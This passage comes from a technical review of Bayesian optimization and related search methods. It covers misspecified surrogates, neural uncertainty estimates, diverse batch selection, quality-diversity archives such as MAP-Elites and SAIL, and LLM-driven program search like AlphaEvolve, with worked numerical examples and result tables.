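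Auer and colleagues object to a constant rate of random tests because regret, summed over all rounds, then grows linearly. Bull instead counts only the best design found, so poor random tests use up budget but do not worsen the final answer. Random picks also did well in De Ath and colleagues' benchmarks. However, the guarantee applies only in the long run. If a tenth of the tests are random, it takes about 3,000 measurements to have a 95% chance that a random test hits a region holding 1% of the designs, ten times the 299 that a purely random audit needs.

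Berkenkamp and colleagues instead make the optimistic rule consider rougher and rougher functions. In round $t$, the surrogate uses the length

$$\ell_t = \frac{\ell_0}{g(t)},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the initial guess and $g(t)$ grows slowly without limit. The loop also raises its limit on how complex the function may be. The regret bound has two phases. Until the surrogate's class of functions includes the true one, the loop may lose a constant amount in every round. After that, the usual guarantee applies, with extra exploration as the price.

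How fast $g$ grows strongly affects both phases. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention $g(t)=\ln t$ as a choice that works in theory. With this choice, if the initial length is twice the true one and nothing else is wrong, the first phase lasts about 7 rounds. It lasts about 150 rounds if the initial length is five times too long, and about 22,000 if it is ten times too long. Faster growth shortens this phase but leaves more to learn in the later one. With a Gaussian kernel, halving every length multiplies the bound on how much there is to learn by $2^d$, which is 1,024 for ten variables. For practical use, they let researchers set an acceptable level of regret over time, and the loop shortens its lengths when its estimated regret falls below that level.

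This method assumes that the true function belongs to the kernel's family for some length. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, drop that assumption and require only that some function in the surrogate's class stays within $\epsilon$ of the truth everywhere. If the researchers know $\epsilon$, the loop can keep the usual optimistic rule but raise its multiplier from $\beta_t$ standard deviations to

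$$\beta_t + \epsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the surrogate assumes. (Here $\beta_t$ is the multiplier itself, not its square as in the earlier formula.) The extra term grows because repeated measurements average out noise but not a systematic error in the model. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, it adds one standard deviation after 100 rounds and ten after 10,000.

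When $\epsilon$ is unknown, Bogunovic and Krause use phases that double in length. In each phase, the loop measures the most uncertain of the remaining designs, and only at the end does it look at the results. It drops every design whose upper value is below another design's lower value, then starts the next phase with a fresh surrogate. The best design may be among those dropped, but a nearly equal one survives each phase. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound matches that of the first method:

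$$R_T = \tilde O\!\left(B\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \gamma_T\sqrt{T} + \epsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}\right),$$

where $B$ limits the function's complexity and $\gamma_T$ is again the most that $T$ measurements could reveal.

The last term grows at least in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per round need not shrink to zero. Bogunovic and Krause show that, in general, no method can avoid a loss proportional to $\epsilon T$. The allowance also gives little protection against an unseen spike, because $\epsilon$ has to cover the model's worst error anywhere, including the blind spot. A spike of height 5 that no function in the class can fit requires an $\epsilon$ of several units, which makes the guarantee very weak.

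### Do neural networks know where they are ignorant?

Many campaigns use neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. In *Pseudo-Bayesian Optimization*, Chen and Lam (2023) describe what any surrogate needs for convergence when measurements have no noise. Where measurements accumulate, its predictions must approach the truth and its uncertainty must shrink to zero. Its uncertainty must stay above zero wherever no measurement is close, and the acquisition rule must give a positive score to every design that is still uncertain. Using the distance to the nearest measurement as the uncertainty meets the uncertainty requirements automatically. The spread among the trees of a random forest may not meet them, and Chen and Lam warn that it can be far too small in unexplored areas.

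The most popular way to get a spread from neural networks is a *deep ensemble*, several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their average is the prediction and their disagreement is the spread. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of surrogates for engineering simulations, points out that this method doesn't compare a new design with the training data. If all the networks make the same mistake, the spread is narrow.

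Suppose ten networks have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The spread among the networks is about a third of the typical error of their average. If the standard deviation for D should be 4, the ensemble gives about 1.3. D's upper value is then just under 7, so the loop stays with C.

Ensembles nonetheless do well in comparisons. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls them the de facto gold standard for neural networks, including for detecting inputs unlike the training data. It adds that their advantage narrows once each network's own uncertainty is well calibrated. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compares methods on models of turbulent flow. Outside the training range, a Gaussian process made the most accurate predictions, but an ensemble's uncertainty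 estimates scored better on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. A Gaussian process's spread follows a preset function of distance, which can also be wrong.

Uncertainty estimates that are good on average may still be of little use to a search. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) designed patterned metal surfaces that let some radio frequencies through and block others. They sampled 10,000 random patterns from about 35 trillion possible ones and trained their networks on 8,000 of them. They measured uncertainty in two ways, by the disagreement among ten networks and by how badly a prediction violated a law of electromagnetism. On 1,000 random patterns held back for testing, both measures had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with the actual error.

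They then used each method to run 100 searches for a surface that blocks a given band, a response rare in the training data. A search succeeded if its best design came close enough to the target in an accurate simulation.

| What steered the search | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 28% |
| Disagreement among networks | 24% |
| Violation of physics | 23% |
| Disagreement, with some simulation results fed back | 52% |
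| Violation of physics, with some simulation results fed back | 45% |
| Accurate simulation of every design | 79% |

Steering by uncertainty alone did no better than steering by predictions. The success rate roughly doubled when the search also used an accurate simulation of one design at each step. Xue and colleagues did not test these simulations without an uncertainty measure, so the simulations alone may account for most of the gain. Their text describes a search that favors designs with high uncertainty, but their pseudocode keeps those with the lowest, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The correlations came from random patterns like those in the training data, but a search for a rare response soon moves to patterns unlike them.

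### Too much uncertainty at the edges

A loop can also fail because its surrogate is uncertain about too much of the search space. Suppose each of ten variables runs from 0 to 1 and the only measurement is at the center. With a length scale $\ell$ of 1, the spread of the surrogate's prediction is 47% of its maximum at the middle of a face but 96% at a corner. An optimistic rule therefore starts with the corners, of which there are 1,024 with ten variables and more than a million with twenty.

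*How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) describes how the loop can use up its evaluation budget testing corners of the search space. Testing a corner is reasonable in itself, since the surrogate is most uncertain there. But when the kernel has a short length scale, a result at one corner reveals little about the next corner or the interior, so the loop tests corner after corner while most of the space stays unexplored. The paper credits Swersky (2017) with observing that uncertainty tends to peak at the boundary, an effect that fades as data accumulate. Thompson sampling largely avoids this problem because the peak of a randomly drawn function usually lies in the interior.

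*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that with a linear surrogate, expected improvement and upper-value rules always choose a design on the boundary. In the simplest case, where the model has no constant term and the space is centered on zero, moving a promising design outward raises its predicted value and the spread of that prediction in the same proportion, so no interior design can have the highest score.

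Some remedies for overconfidence make this problem worse. Shorter length scales and larger multipliers both raise the upper values of remote designs, and in many dimensions most remote designs are near an edge. *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization* (Bånkestad, 2026) therefore keeps the surrogate's predictions unchanged and adjusts only how much weight the acquisition rule gives to uncertainty in different parts of the space. In controlled experiments, the default preference for the boundary affected which optima the search reached. On standard test functions and simulated robot-pushing tasks, three alternative weightings often reduced regret, especially early in the search.

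The method can still work on problems with many variables. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that the data needed for equally precise modeling grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the surrogate's parameters become harder to fit. Yet in several recent studies, the basic procedure with only small changes has matched the best specialized methods on such problems.

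## Do diverse batches keep a search from settling too early?

A laboratory that tests fifty compounds overnight has to choose all fifty before it sees any results. If it picks the fifty with the highest scores, they will usually be close variants of one another, because a surrogate model gives similar designs similar predictions and similar uncertainties. Testing the compounds one at a time would let the laboratory use each result to update the scores of similar designs before choosing the next, which it can't do within a batch.

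Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, note that an optimistic rule would pick the same design for every place in the batch. Forbidding repeats doesn't help much, because the next-highest scores usually belong to that design's neighbors. Under the Gaussian process formula given earlier, measuring one design cuts the spread at another design $0.1\ell$ away to 10% of its original size, so a second test there adds little information. *Apax* (2025), which describes software for modeling the forces between atoms, gives an example in which picking the most uncertain snapshots from a simulation tends to return consecutive ones.

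Diversifying a batch could keep the laboratory from running experiments that provide the same information. It could also bring in designs that the surrogate underrates. Most methods reduce the redundancy, but whether they include underrated designs depends on which designs they can choose from.

### Pretending that a result has come back

In a Gaussian process, the spread depends on where the laboratory has measured, not on what it found. The method of Desautels and colleagues uses this property to build a batch, because the loop can calculate how a measurement will shrink the spreads before its result arrives.

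1. Choose the design with the highest upper value.
2. Recalculate every spread as if the laboratory had already measured that design, but leave all predictions unchanged.
3. Choose the design that now has the highest upper value, and repeat until the batch is full.
4. Measure the whole batch and update the predictions with the real results.

Leaving the predictions unchanged is the same as assuming that each result exactly matched its prediction. Suppose three designs, X, Y and Z, each have a spread of 2, and the upper value is two spreads above the prediction. Y is a close variant of X, $0.1\ell$ away, and Z is unlike either.

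| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 7 | 6.9 | 5 |
| Upper value at first | 11 | 10.9 | 9 |
| Upper value once X is in the batch | 7 | 7.3 | 9 |

The second place goes to Z instead of Y. This method doesn't help greedy selection, because the predictions haven't changed and Y still has the second-highest one.

The spreads used for the later choices in a batch are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the pending measurements had already been made. Desautels and colleagues prove that they are too narrow by a factor of at most $e^{I}$, where $I$ is the information that the pending measurements will provide about the function. Raising the multiplier by the largest such factor corrects for this. If a batch can provide at most one unit of information, the multiplier must be 2.7 times as large. With this correction, the bound on total regret exceeds the one-at-a-time bound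 only by a constant factor that doesn't depend on the batch size, provided batches grow very slowly with the length of the campaign.

*Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) combines optimistic selection with pure exploration in the same batch. If testing a batch of $K$ designs costs the same as testing one, its regret bound improves on the bound for testing designs one at a time by a factor of about $\sqrt K$.

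The pretended result can also be a fixed number or a random draw from the prediction. Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *Efficient Conditioning*, show that with a Gaussian process all these versions shrink the spreads identically. Other surrogates may not respond to a pretended result. A neural network's predictions stay the same until someone retrains it, so in their test the search picked the same design every time. Retraining after each pick restored variety but took about 15 times as long as updating a Gaussian process. With a random forest of 200 trees, the search kept picking the same design even after they rebuilt the forest, because a single invented result had too little influence on the trees.

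Their experiments also show that diversity is not enough by itself. On a noisy test function with six variables, batches of three random designs were at least as spread out as those of the two pretending methods. But the random batches reached a value of only −1.88, while the other two reached −2.90 and −2.95. (Lower is better, and the minimum is about −3.32.)

### Lowering the scores of nearby designs

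González, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization*, keep designs apart by reducing the scores around each one already in the batch. They assume a limit $L$ on how steeply the true function can rise. If the best possible value is $M$, a design worth $f(x)$ cannot have the optimum within a distance of

$$r = \frac{M - f(x)}{L}.$$

Since $f(x)$ is still unknown, they use its predicted value $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The probability that a candidate at distance $d$ lies outside the excluded zone is

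$$\varphi(d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Ld - M + \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal cumulative distribution. The loop multiplies each candidate's score by this probability, picks the highest, and repeats. With $M=10$, $\mu=7$, $L=2$ and $\sigma=1$, a candidate at the same spot keeps 0.1% of its score, one at distance 1.5 keeps half, and one at distance 3 keeps nearly all of it. Unlike pretended results, this also spreads out greedy batches.

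In practice, the loop has to estimate $M$ and $L$. González and colleagues suggest using the best result so far for $M$ and the steepest slope of the surrogate's predictions for $L$. If the surrogate has smoothed over a narrow peak, its slopes are too gentle and the zones are too wide. In the example, if the true limit were 20 instead of 2, the correct radius would be 0.15 instead of 1.5. A peak at distance 1 would then be outside the correct zone, but the loop would still cut its score to 16%, though only until the next batch.

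On a function with many peaks, searching one design at a time led for the first ten measurements, but batches of five with these penalties then overtook it. González and colleagues attribute this to the batches reaching regions that the one-at-a-time search could not. This is some evidence that spreading out a batch can help a search escape a poor region. In another test with five variables and a fixed time limit, optimistic batches of 20 with the penalties came within 1.4 of the optimum on average, compared with 2.8 for batches of one optimistic choice and 19 random ones, and 11.9 for the one-at-a-time search. The time limit favored batches because they could measure more designs.

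Clustering is a simpler way to avoid near-duplicates. Espinosa Castañeda, Dale and colleagues (2026) tested one version in *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives*. The loop keeps the top-scoring 10% of candidates, sorts them into as many groups as the batch has places, and measures the most central member of each group.

### Determinantal point processes

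A *determinantal point process* is a rule for drawing random sets in which similar items seldom appear together. Each design $i$ has a quality $q_i$, such as its predicted value, and each pair has a similarity $S_{ij}$, here between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing a batch is proportional to the determinant of the matrix with entries $q_i S_{ij} q_j$, which equals the product of the squared qualities times the determinant of the similarities. For two designs, this is

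$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\,\bigl(1 - S_{12}^2\bigr).$$

Two designs of quality 8 with a similarity of 0.9 score $64 \times 64 \times 0.19 = 778$. Designs of quality 8 and 6 with a similarity of 0.1 score $64 \times 36 \times 0.99 = 2{,}281$. A random draw weighted by these scores would pick the second pair about 75% of the time, and a method that maximizes the determinant would always pick it.

The formula can favor a design with a low prediction, but not if the prediction is too low. If the first design and its near copy both have quality 8, a completely different design needs a quality above $8\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 3.5, to beat the copy. If the surrogate underrates the different design so much that its quality falls below this threshold, the formula still favors the copy, even though testing it would be nearly redundant.

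*Batched Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization via Determinantal Point Processes* (2016) proposed this approach for searches that use a Gaussian process. *Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (Fromer, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later compared a version based on Thompson sampling with other batch rules on two chemical libraries. The first held 39,312 compounds tested against a bacterium, and each campaign measured 50 random compounds and then ten batches of 50. The second held about 133,000 small molecules, and the goal was to find those with the largest gap between two electron energy levels. Each of those campaigns started with 100 random molecules and added twenty batches of 100.

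| Rule | Best 197 antibiotics found | Best 14 molecules found after 10 batches | Best 14 found after 20 batches | Best 1% of molecules found after 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 11% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| Optimistic rule, top scores | 12% | 10% | 93% | 66% |
| Optimistic rule, pretended results | 10% | 80% | 100% | 54% |
| Determinantal point process | 4% | 41% | 94% | 59% |
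| Most likely to be best | 14% | 40% | 100% | 63% |

In the larger library, the diverse batches found the few very best molecules much sooner, but they found fewer of the merely good ones. On the antibiotics, the determinantal point process did worse than greedy selection. The two optimistic rules are not exactly comparable, because the version with pretended results also gave more weight to uncertainty.

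The last rule in the table, which Fromer and colleagues propose, has no separate term for diversity. It picks the designs with the highest probability, under the surrogate, of being the best of all. They illustrate it with three designs predicted at 10, 5 and 0. The first two are very uncertain but almost perfectly correlated, and the third has a narrow spread. The second has almost no chance of being the best, because when it turns out well, the first almost always turns out better. The third has a 16% chance, because the first two could both turn out badly. For a batch of two, the rule therefore picks the first and the third, even though the third has the lowest prediction. The rule works only if the surrogate's correlations are realistic.

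### Batches or one at a time?

With the same number of measurements, choosing one design at a time usually does better than choosing in batches, because every choice can draw on all earlier results. Nagaswetha and Pathak ran 150 measurements on a ten-variable test function where lower is better and the best possible value is 0. One-at-a-time selection reached 4.7 on average. Batches of ten with pretended results reached 10.7 or 12.4, depending on the version, and random batches reached 23.9. But the batches needed only 15 rounds, and after 15 rounds the one-at-a-time search was still at about 35.

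Andersen, Rausch-Dupont and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ligand discovery by combining Bayesian optimization with MMGBSA-based binding affinity calculations*, made the same comparison in virtual screening. They searched 59,356 compounds for those that bind most strongly to a cancer-related protein, as estimated by a molecular simulation. Each campaign used expected improvement to choose about 3,600 compounds to score, either one at a time or in batches of 600. With their better description of the molecules, one-at-a-time selection found 79.9% of the top 1%, compared with 78.4% for batches. With another description, the figures were 62.7% and 59.9%.

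The first gap is about nine compounds, and results varied considerably with the starting molecule. But selecting one compound at a time did better on every data set and with every surrogate tested, especially early on. In a second library, with a random forest as the surrogate, the gap reached 18 percentage points.

The batches in this study were chosen by top score alone, with no step to spread them out, so the results don't show how much of the gap a diverse batch would have closed. The one-at-a-time search did better, but it can take far longer. If each simulation took a day and the laboratory could run 600 at once, the batches would finish in six days and the one-at-a-time search in almost ten years.

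Despite frequent updates, some one-at-a-time campaigns stopped improving after about 1,000 compounds and then suddenly recovered. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the surrogate was temporarily trapped in one region of chemical space. They saw no such plateau with batches, though they note that one result per 600 compounds may be too coarse to reveal it. Starting from a diverse set of molecules, or using slightly larger batches, helped reduce the problem.

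Removing redundancy from a batch doesn't always change the outcome much. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* (2025) warns that measuring only the highest-predicted protein variants makes the next surrogate's training data too uniform. Its batch selector, which uses placeholder results, made batches more diverse but had limited effect in simulations on 20 proteins. Most of the improvement came from adding a protein language model's outputs to the training data.

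### Can a diverse batch reach an underrated design?

Suppose that in the five-design example A, B and C belong to one family, while D and E each belong to their own. In each round, the laboratory measures the design with the highest prediction from each of the two families with the highest predictions. It starts with A and E, whose measured values are 5 and 3. The highest predictions left in each family are then 8 for B and 4 for D, so it measures both and finds that D's value is 10. Here, diversity corrects the underestimate of D in the second round.

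Now suppose that only the three designs with the highest predictions can enter the selection. D can never be selected, whatever rule the loop applies after this cut, because A, B and C stay above D's prediction of 4 even after the laboratory has measured them. In general, if each label changes only the measured design's prediction, a cut that keeps the top $m$ designs permanently excludes a design when at least $m$ others have both a prediction and a true value above that design's prediction.

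Such cuts are common because comparing every pair of candidates takes a lot of computation. For most of the batch rules they tested, Fromer and colleagues first kept only the 10,000 candidates with the highest predictions. In the larger library, this removed over 92% of the molecules in each round. The time to draw joint samples grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so sampling from the whole library would have taken over 2,000 times as long.

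Limiting the picks to the molecules with the top 10,000 predictions helps on average. Random picks from this group found 15% of the best 1% of molecules, whereas the same number of random picks from the whole library would find about 1.6%. But an excellent molecule with a very low prediction could be picked only if later results raised that prediction.

*Determinantal point process sampling for bioacoustic active learning* (2026) builds its pool from the highest-scoring animal sound recordings plus a random share, so that low-scoring recordings can also be selected. The random share starts at 40% and falls to 15% once there are 300 labels. In a pool of 1,500, that final share is 225 random candidates. These have a 90% chance of including at least one member of a region that holds 1% of all candidates, but only a 20% chance if the region holds 0.1%. The determinantal point process must then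 pick that candidate from the pool, which is possible because the method adds a small amount to every score so that none is zero.

A batch can be diverse internally and still return to the same few regions every round. Espinosa Castañeda and colleagues tested a method that compares candidates with the data already collected as well as with each other. They wanted the data to help predict properties not used in the selection as well. When one property guided the selection and two were left out, this method did worse than random sampling on the omitted properties in 20 of 120 cases. A determinantal point process applied after a cut to the top-scoring 10% of candidates did worse than random sampling in 50 of 120. The methods also differed in other ways, and the scores measured disagreement between models instead of predicted value, so this is only indirect evidence against the cut.

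When a program generates the candidates, it can leave out designs before any ranking begins. *Diverse Mini-Batch Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Chemical Exploration* (2025) uses a determinantal point process to pick a varied subset of the molecules that a drug-design program has just proposed. If the program proposes only variations on familiar molecules, the subset will contain only those variations. Learning from a diverse subset may still broaden later proposals.

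Random draws from the surrogate have a similar limit. *B3O* (2026) found that on three test functions, batches chosen by Thompson sampling quickly lost diversity in the early rounds, which suggests that the draws were converging on a few peaks.

Diversity also depends on how the loop measures similarity. In chemistry, an *activity cliff* is a pair of nearly identical molecules with very different activity. *Improving hit discovery by integrating activity cliff sensitivity into active learning* notes that most selection methods rarely account for such pairs. A determinantal point process would treat the two molecules as duplicates and tend to select only one for measurement, possibly the inactive one.

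The important feature may even be missing from the data. *Docking-score landscapes shape active-learning performance across Vina, Glide, and SILCS* found that scores from one docking program were harder to predict from a molecule's two-dimensional structure than scores from the other two, probably because they depend more on how the molecule sits in the protein, which the two-dimensional structure does not record. The selection rule could then treat two molecules as similar even though they fit the protein very differently.

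If a similarity measure ignores a feature, a diverse batch includes that feature only by chance. Suppose 1% of catalyst recipes contain a trace additive that makes them excellent, but the loop compares recipes only by their main ingredients. If the additive is unrelated to those ingredients and to the predictions, a batch of ten has about a 10% chance of including it, however much the main ingredients vary.

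## What is gained by searching for many different good designs?

A diverse batch varies the designs within one round, but the next round can return to the same few families. *Quality-diversity search* makes variety a goal of the whole campaign. It sorts designs into kinds and keeps the best one found of each kind, even if it is far worse than the best design overall. The weaker designs are starting points for new ones and backups if the best design turns out to be unusable.

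### A maze that misleads the search

The idea grew out of *novelty search*, which ignores quality. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) searched for neural networks that could steer a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary evolutionary search keeps altering the best networks found so far, in this case those whose robots finished nearest the goal. But the maze had dead ends close to the goal. A robot stuck in one scored better than a robot partway along the only working route, so the search kept altering the wrong networks.

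The scores were accurate, but they poorly predicted which networks would lead to better ones. A promising starting point could therefore rank too low for the search to use it, much as if its score had been falsely low.

Novelty search instead rewards a robot for finishing where few others have. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing points among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones, a robot that finishes at $x$ scores

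$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{distance}(x,\mu_i).$$

Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there again earns almost nothing.

| Rule for choosing which networks to alter | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Most novel | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
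| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the hard maze, distance to the goal guided the search no better than chance. Novelty search lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, because robots could then wander off in endless new directions without learning anything about the maze. Its success therefore depended on the maze limiting how many different ways robots could behave. It also needed about 35,000 simulated runs per solution in the hard maze, far more than a laboratory could carry out.

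### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, brought quality back in. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows.

1. *Divide.* The user chooses some features, such as a molecule's size and cost, and divides each into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. *Start.* The algorithm measures some random designs and keeps the best one in each cell.
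3. *Alter.* It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the design there, or combines designs from two cells.
4. *Measure.* It determines the new design's value and features.
5. *Compare.* The new design takes its cell if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a lower value. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. *Repeat.* Steps 3 to 5 continue until the budget runs out.

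A small example has four cells and starts with three random molecules worth 6, 4 and 2. The first two are both small and cheap, so of those two only the one worth 6 stays.

| Step | Small, cheap | Small, costly | Large, cheap | Large, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | – | 2 | – |
| Altering the 2 gives a large, costly molecule worth 5 | 6 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Altering the 6 gives a small, cheap molecule worth 5 | 6 | – | 2 | 5 |
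| Altering the new 5 gives a large, costly molecule worth 9 | 6 | – | 2 | 9 |

The best molecule descends from the worst one in the archive. A search that altered only the highest-scoring molecule would have kept working on the one that scored 6. The cell for small, costly molecules is still empty, either because no such molecule exists or because the search has not produced one.

Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better top design than standard methods do, because it explores more of the search space. They describe their experiments as preliminary.

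The basic algorithm has no surrogate, so it has no wrong predictions to correct, but noise can still cause errors. A design that scores well by chance may keep its cell for a long time, because the algorithm never measures a design again once it occupies a cell.

### Adding a surrogate

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many measurements. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018) write in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* that one archive of walking patterns for a six-legged robot took twenty million. Their method, SAIL, replaces most of the measurements with predictions from a Gaussian process.

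SAIL first measures a set of designs spread evenly over the design space and fits the surrogate to them. MAP-Elites then runs on the surrogate alone, keeping the design with the highest upper value in each cell. SAIL picks cells spread evenly across the grid, measures the designs in them, retrains the surrogate and builds a new map. It repeats this until the budget runs out, then builds a final map that ranks designs by predicted value only.

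Gaier and colleagues chose upper values over expected improvement because expected improvement would be close to zero for designs in weaker cells, which would have almost no chance of beating the best result so far.

The main test was to find low-drag wing cross-sections that kept the lift and area of an existing one. The two features were the height of the highest point and its position along the wing. The grid had 625 cells, of which 577 were achievable. SAIL simulated 50 designs at the start, then 10 per round, up to 1,000 in total.

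With those 1,000 simulations, it found near-optimal designs across the grid. MAP-Elites did worse with 100,000 simulations. CMA-ES, a standard optimizer, needed about 1,000 simulations to reach similar quality in a single cell, or 577,000 for the whole grid. Using a separate surrogate in each cell made CMA-ES roughly ten times as efficient, which still implies more than 50,000 simulations for the grid.

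SAIL needs so few evaluations because all the cells share one surrogate. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), an earlier paper on the method, points out that designs close together on the map tend to perform similarly, so a result in one cell improves the predictions for its neighbors.

Gaier and colleagues also varied how SAIL ranked designs within cells, then checked the surrogate's accuracy on the best designs that CMA-ES had found. Ranking by predicted value alone or by uncertainty alone gave a more accurate surrogate than sampling the space evenly. Ranking by upper value gave the most accurate surrogate, with about a tenth of the squared error of even sampling.

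The method works most easily when the features take little computation, as a wing's height does. If a feature can be measured only by testing the design, such as how a robot moves, the loop has to predict that feature too and may put the design in the wrong cell.

### Errors inside the archive

An archive that keeps the design with the highest prediction in each cell is subject to the optimizer's curse in every cell. In the earlier example with ten equally good molecules, the top prediction was too high by 15.4 on average. If each of 577 cells had ten such molecules with independent errors, the predictions across the whole map would be about 15 points too high on average. Checking the map would take 577 measurements, plus more to replace the designs that fall short.

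The damage was small on the wing problem. When Gaier and colleagues simulated the designs in SAIL's final map, 90% of the drag predictions were within 5% of the true value. This was a favorable case for a surrogate, because ten numbers described each wing, in a format engineers had refined over years.

A falsely high prediction can also push a better design out of its cell. Suppose a cell holds a design with a measured value of 7, and a new design replaces it because its predicted value is 9, though its true value is 5. SAIL recovers the better design because it starts each new map from all the measured designs. A program that overwrote the old design without keeping a copy would lose it.

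The archive helps correct false lows mainly because each design competes only with others in its own cell. In the five-design loop, C permanently kept D from being tested. If D had a cell to itself, the loop would test it whenever that cell came up, however low its prediction. But if C and D shared a cell and the loop ranked them by prediction, C would still block D. Ranking them by upper values could get D tested, provided the surrogate assigned D high uncertainty.

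Cell size therefore matters a great deal. Dividing the sixty million catalyst recipes evenly among 625 cells would still leave nearly 100,000 recipes competing in each one.

### Other ways to aim at several optima

A *generative flow network* has no cells. It builds a design step by step, for example by adding one fragment at a time to a molecule, and learns to produce each finished design $x$ with probability

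$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')},$$

where the reward $R$ can be the surrogate's prediction. The network assigns a flow to every partial design. Training adjusts these flows until the flow into each partial design equals the flow out of it and the flow into each finished design equals its reward. Choosing each next step in proportion to its flow then gives the probabilities above.

When the five-design loop got stuck, the predictions for A to E were 5, 6, 7, 4 and 5. A perfectly trained flow network would propose D 15% of the time, so ten draws would have an 80% chance of including it. In a large space, though, the many mediocre designs would take up most of the draws. Users therefore often raise the reward to a power, which favors the top designs but makes the network propose underrated ones less often. With an eighth power, D's share falls to 0.8%. Training is also imperfect, and a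 network that learns mainly from its own designs may never discover a region it doesn't already visit.

Bayesian optimization can instead require a minimum difference between solutions. The loop looks for the best design $x_1$, then for

$$x_i = \arg\max_x f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta(x, x_j) \ge \tau \ \text{ for all } j < i,$$

where $\delta$ measures how different two designs are and $\tau$ is the required difference. This reserves a place for a design far from the leader, even if its prediction is much lower. It does not protect an underrated design that lies too close to the leader, because the rule excludes that design until its own prediction takes the lead.

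A third approach runs several populations, or *islands*, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best designs. Frequent exchange spreads good designs faster but makes the islands more alike. Completely separate campaigns avoid that problem, but each gets a smaller budget. Suppose a full-length campaign has a 20% chance of finding the best region. If a campaign a quarter as long has a 10% chance, four of them together have a 34% chance. If the short campaign has only a 5% chance, four together have a 19% chance, and splitting the budget gains nothing.

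Restarting from a partial result saves some of that computing time. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026), which simplifies quantum circuits, uses three islands. Programs on one island always start from the original problem, while those on the other two continue from intermediate states that earlier runs reached. This leaves more computing time for the later steps, but only programs on the first island can undo a bad early choice.

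### Archives in program search

Most of the recent work on such archives concerns computer programs. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), language models propose changes to existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and a database supplies earlier programs for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm needs when applied recursively.

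These systems usually run every program they generate, so no surrogate can underestimate a program's score. They can still miss good programs, because the programs they build on determine which new ones they generate. As in the maze, a program with a poor score may be a few changes away from an excellent one. The AlphaEvolve database therefore combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island-based populations.

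Later systems vary the same scheme. *RankEvolve* (2026), which designs search-engine algorithms, gives each island a grid with two features, code length and how much the code differs from the rest of the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as typical features. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives the language model a summary of its own island's best programs and some from neighboring islands, and the model selects which to use. *DEI* (2026) also varies the source of proposals by combining different language models in one search.

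### Does the diversity help?

Reported tests of whole systems seldom show what is gained by searching for many different good designs. When *AlphaEvolve* ran without evolution, repeatedly giving the language model the same initial program, results were clearly worse on both tasks tested. But this change removed all use of earlier programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its island-based system beat two rivals on 6 of 9 problems with equal budgets, but the systems differed in many other ways.

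In *LEVI*, Tanveer (2026) tested the system's diversity components by removing each one separately. LEVI first asks a language model for a series of programs that differ in structure, and keeps even those that score poorly. It then stores programs in a grid based on features of their code and behavior. The tests covered two scheduling problems, with three runs per version and 750 evaluations per run.

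| Version | Transaction scheduling | Scheduling on interruptible cloud computers |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Without diverse starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |
| With weaker grid features | 68.0 | 45.2 |

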